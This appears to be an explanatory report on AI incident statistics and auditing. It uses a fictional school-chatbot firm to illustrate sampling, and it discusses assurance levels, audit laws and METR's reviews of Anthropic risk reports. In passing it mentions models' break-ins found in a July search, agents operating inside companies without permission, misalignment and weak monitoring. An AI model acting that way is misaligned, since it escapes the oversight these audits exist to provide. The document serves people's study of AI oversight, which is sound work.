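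Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 456 of the incidents, or 95%. In 77.1% of all cases, the program found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires after a system goes on the market. Who detected an incident seemed closely connected to compliance, since 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring may be the most effective step available to companies.

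These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the 95% depends heavily on how incidents get into the database. Suppose companies find 100 problems themselves and fix 98 of them without reporting them, while outsiders find another 38. The database would contain 40 incidents, and outsiders would have found 95% of them, even though companies had found 72% of all the problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3%. That study measured something different, but it suggests that such percentages vary a lot with the source of the records.

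The 77.1% figure measures what news stories mention. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the software company's monitoring, so the keyword search may find no mention of it even if the monitoring was excellent. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect limits in reporting, and they haven't yet checked the program's coding against expert judgement.

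Most of the incidents also happened before the duties applied. The EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were never due to apply before August 2026. The study still based its Article 72 figures on all 480 cases, but assessed only 219 of them under data protection law. It gives a rough measure of how often such monitoring was publicly visible, but it can't show how many companies broke the law.

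The link between internal detection and compliance has a more basic flaw, because the program judged compliance with Article 72 partly by how the incident was detected. If it counted every internally detected incident as evidence of monitoring, and found monitoring keywords in 5% of the other stories, internally detected incidents would score 100% and the others 5%, whatever else the companies did. The real coding can't have been quite that simple, since three of the 24 internal cases didn't pass, but it still creates some of the gap that the study reports as a finding.

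The comparison under NIST's framework has less of this problem, and its gap is much smaller, at 95.8% to 58.1%. But it still rests on only 24 cases, and a company that announces its own mistake will usually say it investigated and fixed it, which gives the program more keywords to find.

### Separating harm from exposure

A rising number of incidents can mean that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to tell these explanations apart. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm (*H*) and total exposure (*E*) in two periods and compares the ratio *H*/*E*.

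If exposure and harm per exposure both rise, the problem is "escalating". If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, it is "mitigating", even though total harm may still be growing. If exposure falls while harm per exposure rises, it is "concentrating", and if both fall, it is "receding". When the evidence is too poor to tell, the analyst is supposed to call the problem unclassifiable.

| Question | Harm, first year to second | Exposure, first year to second | Result |
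|---|---|---|---|
| US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2.4 million to 4 million bad replies | 4 million to 12 million conversations | Mitigating |
| US autonomous vehicle crashes | 537 to 1,021 | 57 million to 187 million miles | Mitigating |
| AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms | Sources conflict | Unknown | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors | Only minimum counts | Rising at an uncertain rate | Unclassifiable |
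| Deepfake investment scams | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

The vehicle result is the more convincing of the two "mitigating" results. Companies must report these crashes to a US regulator, and the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The mileage for 2025 is partly extrapolated from one company's announcements, but only a large error would reverse the trend.

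Raw incident counts were almost useless for chatbots. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each involving one harmful conversation. It had 12 for 2025, which a language model estimated to involve between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two entries that described general patterns instead of single events. In the OECD's database, matches rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

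Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimate mostly from OpenAI's figures. They took the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, 0.15%, and applied it to all US chatbot users. They then multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By their estimate, the share of these conversations with rule-breaking replies fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

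But OpenAI measured those shares on conversations it had chosen because models tend to fail them, so the estimate of four million bad replies is probably far too high. The trend could still be right if this error inflated both years equally. Even then, the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation mostly repeats OpenAI's own test results and extends them to competitors that published no such data, so it isn't independent evidence that the improvement reached users.

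The method accounts for some of this doubt with a simulation that varies all four estimates at random within ranges the analyst chooses. With the ranges used here, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The method treats only the difference, 68%, as classifiable. It gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. The ranges are rough guesses, so the decimals mean little.

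Deliberate attacks are the hardest to classify, because attackers don't announce their attempts and many failures go unreported. In one set of industry reports, data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise and changes in which organisations contributed data, and declined to say whether the risk had risen or fallen.

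## How an audit of AI governance works

After the boy's death, the schools that use Fernhill's chatbot want proof that the company acts quickly when a pupil is in danger. Fernhill tells them that a trained reviewer reads every urgent flag (one that suggests immediate danger) within 24 hours. The promise matters because the one-hour limit for contacting a school starts only when a reviewer finds the danger. An outside auditor can check the promise against evidence from Fernhill's staff and records.

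### Governance, model and application audits

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual division of AI audits into three kinds. A governance audit examines an organisation, a model audit examines a model before anyone builds it into a product, and an application audit examines the product.

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
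|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the company manage its AI work properly? | What can the model do, and where does it fail? | Is the product lawful, and how does it affect people? |
| Typical work | Review procedures, trace design decisions, map responsibilities | Test performance, robustness, data leaks and truthfulness | Check the product's purpose, and measure its effects before and after launch |
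| Access | Documents, staff and premises | The model and its training data | Often only the product's inputs and outputs |
| Main readers | Managers and directors | The developer and companies that build on the model | The public, at least in summary |

Each kind of audit should use the results of the others. If a model audit finds that a model handles teenage slang badly, an application audit of Fernhill's chatbot should check whether the filter makes up for it. A governance audit of the developer should then check whether anyone acts on what companies like Fernhill report.

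Mökander and colleagues want governance and model audits to be compulsory for every developer of language models, and application audits to be more selective. They think governance audits of the companies that build on these models would be hard to carry out because there are so many of them. Fernhill's promise could therefore go unchecked, since an application audit could measure how the chatbot talks to pupils without examining the staff who review flags. Auditing one promise at one company is practical, even if auditing every deployer's procedures may not be.

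*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) applies the same division to systems that produce images, audio and code. It points out that people keep retraining open-source models and uploading new versions, which makes it hard to know which version to audit and when.

AI agents can help people test an application, but they also influence the testers. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to try to make shopping chatbots fail, with and without AI agents that suggested attacks, spotted failures and drafted reports. With the agents, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. However, the testers often accepted the agents' judgements and drafts with little change, so an agent's mistake could easily end up in the findings.

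### Scope and criteria

Fernhill needs a governance audit of one procedure. The company and the auditor first sign a contract that sets out what the audit covers, such as the review of urgent flags in all of Fernhill's products from 1 September to 29 November.

An audit with too narrow a scope can reach conclusions that are correct for the part examined but wrong for the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. Suppose Fernhill also offers its chatbot as a free phone app. An audit of the school version could find that flags are reviewed promptly, even though nobody reads the flags from the app. The paper therefore recommends that auditors be free to widen the scope when they find a problem.

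The audit criterion here is Fernhill's own promise, which is too vague to test. The auditor has to settle several questions before looking at any results:

- Do the 24 hours start when the pupil sends the message or when the flag reaches the reviewers' queue?
- Does a reviewer have to record a decision, or only open the flag?
- Does the promise apply at weekends?
- Does a flag still count if a supervisor later downgrades it to routine?

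Suppose they agree that the clock starts when the pupil sends the message and stops when a decision is recorded, that weekends count, and that downgraded flags are still included. Each alternative would make the promise easier to keep. For example, if the clock started when a flag reached the queue, a flag delayed two days before that could still pass.

In other audits, the criteria come from a law or a standard. Brundage and colleagues find that the most capable AI systems do not yet have universally accepted criteria that are detailed enough. They recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and conditions for success in advance, so that auditors can't adjust these to fit the results.

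### Documents and interviews

The auditor then asks for the written procedure, the reviewers' rota, the log of flags, records of outages, complaints from schools, and every version of the rule for deciding which flags are urgent.

These documents are enough to check the design, meaning whether the procedure would keep the promise if everyone followed it. If the rota has no reviewers between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, a flag raised just after they leave on Friday would wait 64 hours. That would break the promise, so the auditor can fail the design without testing any flags.

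If the rota covers every day, the design may be sound, but the reviewers may not have turned up. Operating effectiveness means that staff followed the procedure and that it worked over the whole period. The auditor needs evidence of what happened to establish this, and interviews are a good place to start.

The auditor should talk to weekend reviewers as well as the safety lead, without managers in the room, and ask them to show how they handled particular flags. A reviewer might explain that when the queue gets long, staff mark a whole page of flags as reviewed and read them later. The times in the log would then be earlier than the actual decisions, so the auditor would need a second record, such as reviewers' notes or messages to schools, to find out when staff made them.

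The auditor could also send a test message on a Saturday night. If nobody responds, the procedure has failed at least once. One quick response would be much weaker evidence that the procedure works, since the reviewer on duty that night may be unusually careful.

### Testing a sample of flags

Suppose Fernhill's log contains 3,600 urgent flags for the 90 days. Checking one against a second record takes about 15 minutes, so checking them all would take about 900 hours. The auditor instead checks 59 chosen at random and finds that all of them received a decision within 24 hours.

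If 5% of flags were late, a random flag would have a 95% chance of being on time, and the chance that 59 in a row were on time would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An auditor who finds all 59 on time can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Fifty-nine is the smallest sample that supports this conclusion, because with 58 flags the chance is still 5.1%. The 3/*n* rule approximates this calculation and gives slightly higher limits.

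Finding no late flags in a sample of only 25 would be much weaker evidence. Even if 5% of all flags were late, a sample of that size would contain no late ones 28% of the time.

| Flags checked, all on time | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Late flags there could still be among 3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 11% | about 400 |
| 59 | 5% | about 180 |
| 299 | 1% | about 36 |

Even 299 clean results would not prove that reviewers read *every* urgent flag in time. A sample can only disprove that claim, since one late flag is enough to show it is false. Fernhill could honestly tell schools that it reviews at least 95% of urgent flags within 24 hours, but schools might ask about the other 5%, which could involve two pupils a day.

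If one of the 59 flags is late, the limit rises to about 8%. To allow for one late flag and still support the 5% limit, an auditor must choose a sample of 93 flags at the start. Adding flags only after finding a late one would lower the confidence below 95%, because it would give the company a second chance to pass.

A late flag in the sample doesn't prove that the company exceeds the 5% limit either. If only 2% of flags were late, a sample of 59 would contain no late flags only about 30% of the time. A company within the limit could therefore easily fail this test. A larger sample that allows for a few late flags would make that less likely.

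The overall rate can also hide a bad weekend shift. About 17 of the 59 flags would fall on a Saturday or Sunday, and 17 clean results support only an upper limit of about 16% on the weekend rate. If the interviews suggest that weekends are the problem, the auditor should take a separate sample of 59 weekend flags.

### Why the list has to be complete

All these calculations assume that every urgent flag had the same chance of being picked. Suppose Fernhill's review software adds a flag to the log only when a reviewer opens it. The auditor then can't pick flags that nobody opened. If there were 400 of these on top of the 3,600 in the log, at least 10% of all urgent flags would have missed the deadline, yet all 59 in the sample could pass. A larger sample from the same log wouldn't include the unopened flags either.

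The auditor therefore has to test the list as well. One way is to pick 59 urgent flags from a record the reviewers don't control, such as the classifier's raw output, and look for each one in the log. If all 59 appear, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are missing. The auditor can also compare daily totals, look for gaps in the serial numbers, and ask schools about emergencies that should have produced a flag.

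This check has limits too. If the classifier was down for a day, neither record will contain that day's flags. Anthropic's July search for break-ins by its models missed an incident for a similar reason.

Even a complete list of flags can leave out pupils in danger, because the classifier may miss their messages. Such a miss doesn't break Fernhill's promise about urgent flags, and the auditor should make this clear to schools.

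### From evidence to report

The auditor now has to weigh evidence that may conflict. An automatic timestamp is usually stronger evidence than a manager's recollection, but not if reviewers were marking whole pages of flags as read. In that case, a message that a school received at a known time is better evidence than either.

Suppose the draft report counts one of the 59 flags as half an hour late. Fernhill replies that this is an error of fact, because its software recorded the pupil's message in Greenwich Mean Time and the decision in British Summer Time, so the true wait was 23.5 hours, not 24.5. The correction would lower the upper limit on the failure rate from about 8% to 5%, so the auditor should check the software's settings before accepting it.

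Fernhill also asks the auditor to delete the finding about reviewers marking whole pages, because this happened only twice and could alarm schools. Fernhill is disputing how much the finding matters, so the auditor should keep it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct errors, add context and respond to preliminary conclusions, but not to influence the outcome unduly. Auditors should document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record.

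The audit report should state the audit's scope, anything left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and the recommendations. Fernhill's auditor might conclude that at least 95% of the urgent flags in the log received a decision within 24 hours. The report should also state that the auditor didn't examine whether the decisions were right. Fernhill's board gets the full report, and schools could get a summary with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair.

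The conclusion should also state what would make it expire. If Fernhill replaces its review software in December, the audit will describe a procedure that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-changing matters such as governance in depth once or twice a year, adding reviews after major changes or incidents, and using continuous automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

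### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spends three weeks testing a single product and one who spends a year inside the company can both report that they found no serious problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. They designed the levels for developers of the most capable models, such as the one behind Fernhill's chatbot. Their estimates of when each level would be feasible date from January 2026.

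| Level | Typical access | What auditors assume | What they can conclude | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of testing one system from outside, with some internal information | Most of what the company tells them is true | The system has no glaring problems | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with a partial view inside key systems, decision records, and interviews across departments | The areas they sampled are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving them | The company followed its procedures in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 |
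| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models, staff and safety-related communications | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has had no undisclosed major training runs, and most concealment would come to light | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or to break well-studied encryption | The company's claims hold even if it tries hard to deceive | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

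For governance, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 audit can reveal that a model will write working attack code, or that a company's documents fall well short of its stated policy. It can't detect gaps between the documents and what staff do, so it provides little evidence that the company's controls work in practice. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and can confirm that staff followed the approval rules for a particular release.

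The test of Fernhill's flags applies the same approach on a small scale and has the same weakness. If someone at Fernhill had falsified the review times, the notes and the raw output together, the 59 perfect results would be worthless as evidence.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might be companies that, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best of its time. It considers AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at present. The possible dates for both depend on significant investment starting soon, so they are closer to targets than forecasts.

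The cost estimates are also rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Even the highest is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, though an AAL-1 audit could be too expensive for a start-up.

Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches that need to be specified more rigorously. They also acknowledge that people in some other fields would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. I still think the labels are useful, because an auditor who uses them has to state the assumptions behind the conclusion.

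### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

A certification body usually checks two things before it certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001. It first checks whether the company is ready and its documents meet the standard, and then whether staff follow those documents in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year between full audits.

A certificate is therefore evidence of more than good paperwork. However, the company sets its own risk criteria and decides which of the standard's listed controls apply to it, though it must justify its choices. Fernhill could give itself 72 hours to review urgent flags, meet that limit and get its certificate. The certificate also covers only the activities it names, which might include the school version of the chatbot but not the phone app.

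Certification auditors also work from samples, but the certificate doesn't give a failure rate. If an auditor looked at ten flags to see the procedure in use, and they were a random sample and all on time, they would support only an upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate. That may be enough to show that the procedure exists and that staff know it, but schools want to know how often it fails.

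A certificate doesn't correspond to any one assurance level. An AAL-1 audit tests whether a particular system has dangerous abilities. Certification doesn't require that test and examines the rest of the company, which an AAL-1 audit reveals little about. A developer could have both a certificate and an AAL-1 audit and still not know whether staff followed its safety procedures before its latest release.

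### Who has to have an audit

| Rule | Who it applies to | What outsiders examine | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports | Yes | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers of some high-risk systems | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Yes | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
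| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | The model, with exceptions | Only for signatories | Since August 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms and search engines | Compliance with the Act | Yes | Every year since 2023 |
| White House accord | Six companies | "Model safety" | No | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

Illinois has the only US AI law that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois law with those in California and New York, which generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

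The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people with the power to carry out its framework.

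The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and make no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

This level of access could support an AAL-2 audit, but the Act doesn't set an assurance level or a sample size. It also doesn't define substantial compliance, so two auditors could disagree about whether a developer that skips its own procedure 5% of the time has complied.

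The Act's duty to write and follow a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028. An audit that spring could check the framework's design but could test only a few months of practice under the Illinois rules. Auditors could look further back if the developer already has a framework under California's law.

Other states have focused first on auditors. California's new laws provide for auditing standards and a public register of auditors, and Virginia is studying whether to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

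The EU requires several kinds of outside assessment, but none is a general audit of how AI developers govern themselves. Under the AI Act, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education and employment, assess their own compliance. Some biometric systems and many products with built-in AI need assessment by an outside body. Developers that sign the Code of Practice must use independent evaluators, mainly to test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

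The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. This is the closest thing to a governance audit, and it covers the platforms' risk assessments, including those in which X failed to mention Grok.

None of these rules would require an audit of Fernhill. The schools could still make one a condition of their contracts.

The White House accord is voluntary. Six companies signed up to what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a self-regulatory framework built on independent audits and internal controls. It had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

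- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor might check. Those standards are internal, so a company could write ones that are easy to meet. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is to monitor "model safety", which could mean anything from testing a chatbot to examining how executives approve a release. Stan also points out that the auditors' work has no deadline. A company that hired an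 auditor on 31 December 2026 could have no completed audit a year later and still have met every deadline.

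## What auditors cannot see or test

Fernhill's promise to review urgent flags within 24 hours was fairly easy to audit because the deadline was specific and the reviews left a log. The largest developers make claims that are much harder to check, such as that the risk of a catastrophe is "low". An auditor has no record of past catastrophes to sample, and the developer holds most of the relevant documents and data and employs most of the relevant staff.

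METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments in 2026 and published the terms of those reviews. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finished in April, covers the February risk report and Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, covers the August report. On 5 November, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a broader investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

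| Review | Scope | Access | Anthropic's rights over the text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, April | Automated research, February report | Confidential supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction; it used neither | Risk very low, but the report's evidence is inadequate |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, 20 October | Misalignment, August report | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction; it used neither | Risk probably low, but the report's case is inadequate |
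| METR, 5 November | Automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| METR, 5 November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

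METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating in all three reviews of the risk reports, but was much less satisfied with the reasons for it. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

### Commitments too vague to fail

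If Fernhill had promised to review urgent flags "promptly", an auditor who found an average wait of three days could call that a failure. Fernhill could reply that three days is prompt for a company with thirty employees, and neither could prove the other wrong.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, but applying it still requires judgment. Even if the pace of progress has doubled, someone has to decide whether AI is a plausible cause and whether further acceleration is likely. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI in the company's research as significant but less than a doubling. METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative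 than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any measure of this kind, so it can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR said only that the July models had plausibly crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' assessment of the situation in October, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her comment appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Some of the difference comes from the three months between July and October, and the rest from words like "plausible" and "likely", which leave each reader to decide how much evidence is enough.

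An auditor can address some of this before looking at any data by asking the company what result would count as a failure. If the company can't name one, the auditor should report that nobody can test the commitment, a finding that would be more informative to schools than a pass.

### Criteria that the company can change

Anthropic changed its research threshold twice between the February and August reports. METR's April review gives one reason why a company might be right to change a criterion. In February, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low. METR was "uncertain" about the second claim, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. By August, Anthropic's threshold also included a doubling of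 the pace of progress, which covers much of the gap METR pointed out.

The February and August reports cover different questions, which a reader comparing their ratings may not notice. In the August report, Anthropic lists five areas where its policy had changed since the previous report, including two thresholds, the dates that risk reports cover and the scope of redactions.

If Fernhill relaxed its promise from 24 hours to 72 halfway through the audited period, a flag that waited 30 hours would be late before the change and on time after it. The auditor could report results under both versions, since the old wording is enough to do the calculation. This is harder when a threshold depends on judgement. An auditor can apply the old wording to a new model, but the company can always reply that it would have interpreted that wording differently.

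### Decisions that leave no record

By February, Anthropic's models had done so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the results no longer separated one model from another. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Five initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

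METR saw only summaries of these conversations, not the messages. Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

Anthropic also told METR in correspondence that one of the five, whom it had counted as a "no", had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. Readers of the published risk report could not have found this miscount, which METR treated as a significant issue in its original review.

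One missing answer did not change METR's conclusion, but auditors can miss much more when staff discuss their concerns informally. Suppose Fernhill's safety lead tells the head of product over lunch that she doesn't trust the new filter, and he persuades her otherwise. The release file will contain her approval but not her earlier doubts, so an auditor who reads only the file will think nobody had any.

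Auditors can use interviews to learn about what they cannot see directly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. METR held about 15 interviews for its November assessment. Interviews can reveal that a conversation took place, but people forget details and often remember having had more doubts than they did about decisions that turned out badly.

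### Evidence that the company selects

Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied a higher risk, which can bias the result even if every conversation is honest. Suppose one person in five changes their answer after a follow-up, whichever answer they gave first. If Anthropic had followed up with all 16 staff, about one of the five alarming answers would have become reassuring and about two of the 11 reassuring answers would have become alarming, leaving about six alarming answers. Following up with only the five would leave about four alarming answers.

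The survey's wording may have pushed answers the same way. Its opening sentence described the survey to staff as a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher level of capability. The table with the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR judged these issues minor but recommended more neutral wording and a larger sample.

An auditor can correct for selected evidence by gathering its own. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's February conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. METR agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

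Outside evidence of that kind is available only for released models. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so Anthropic had chosen nearly all the evidence they saw. For the November assessment, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and talked to researchers who could explain them. According to Brinsa, this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. But METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself, and the public could not try them either.

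A company can also leave out evidence by accident. If an auditor had asked Anthropic in July for every cybersecurity test run with internet access, the company would have handed over an incomplete set, because its own search had missed some.

### Redactions

A company can keep evidence from readers by leaving it out of its own public report or by removing it from the auditor's report.

The October review is an example of the first. Anthropic didn't redact the review, but its public risk report left out some examples that were in the internal version. After reading those examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers still don't know what the examples were.

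In November, Anthropic redacted from METR's text a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its highest-level conclusions, though METR could share the conclusions themselves freely. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the information.

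Small omissions can change a report's message. Brinsa reports that in the private version of its August report, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just under two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version included the estimate but omitted the quoted statement.

Redaction was a much smaller problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the danger of AI agents operating inside companies without permission, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of them had withheld anything important to its conclusions. The November assessment covered how a company speeds up its research, which is among its most valuable secrets. If this pattern continues, readers will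 see the least evidence on the question that most worries Anthropic's chief executive, which is how fast AI is improving itself.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, was wary of this promise when she spoke to Krywko, and expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The promise is also difficult to check. Evidence that Anthropic's research is speeding up dangerously would be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, so the company could truthfully cite commercial sensitivity as its reason for removing it.

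METR's main protection is its right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic could also veto publication of the April and October reviews altogether, which is a greater danger because readers can't allow for a critical review they never hear about. In April, METR could at least say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants to limit this kind of control to redactions in future.

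### Reports and models that change during the review

Auditors need a fixed version to examine, but Anthropic revised its risk reports while METR was reading them. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and then a version it received on 3 March. In April it again wrote two reviews, one of the existing report on automated research and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

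In its original April review, METR objected to how Anthropic had counted the missing survey answer. In the updated April review, it had no issues with the presentation of the evidence, because it assumed that Anthropic would correct the count. Somebody who read only the updated review's assessment could conclude that Anthropic had presented its evidence well from the start. METR seems to have handled this the right way by recommending the original to readers and listing the differences in an appendix.

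The models change too. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and sent the finished versions to Anthropic on 27 April. It said its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model. The August report covers the period up to 15 July. METR's reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days after that date, too late to influence the decisions the report was about.

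### No agreed way to measure the risk

With complete records, fixed criteria and no redactions, an auditor would still have trouble confirming that a risk is low.

The lowest answer staff could choose in Anthropic's survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all 16 had believed the chance was 40% or 1%. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, because it had found in earlier experiments that surveys are a poor guide to AI's effect on people's work.

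For the November assessment, METR had far better data but still got a wide range of estimates. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Analysis | Growth in scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
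| Alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.1 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would hardly have sped up, while at 2.9 times it would be making almost three years of progress in one. Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR said that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well, so an auditor has to choose among them on other grounds. METR's overall judgement that the rate had about doubled also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

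Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work don't measure how much it speeds up research overall. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

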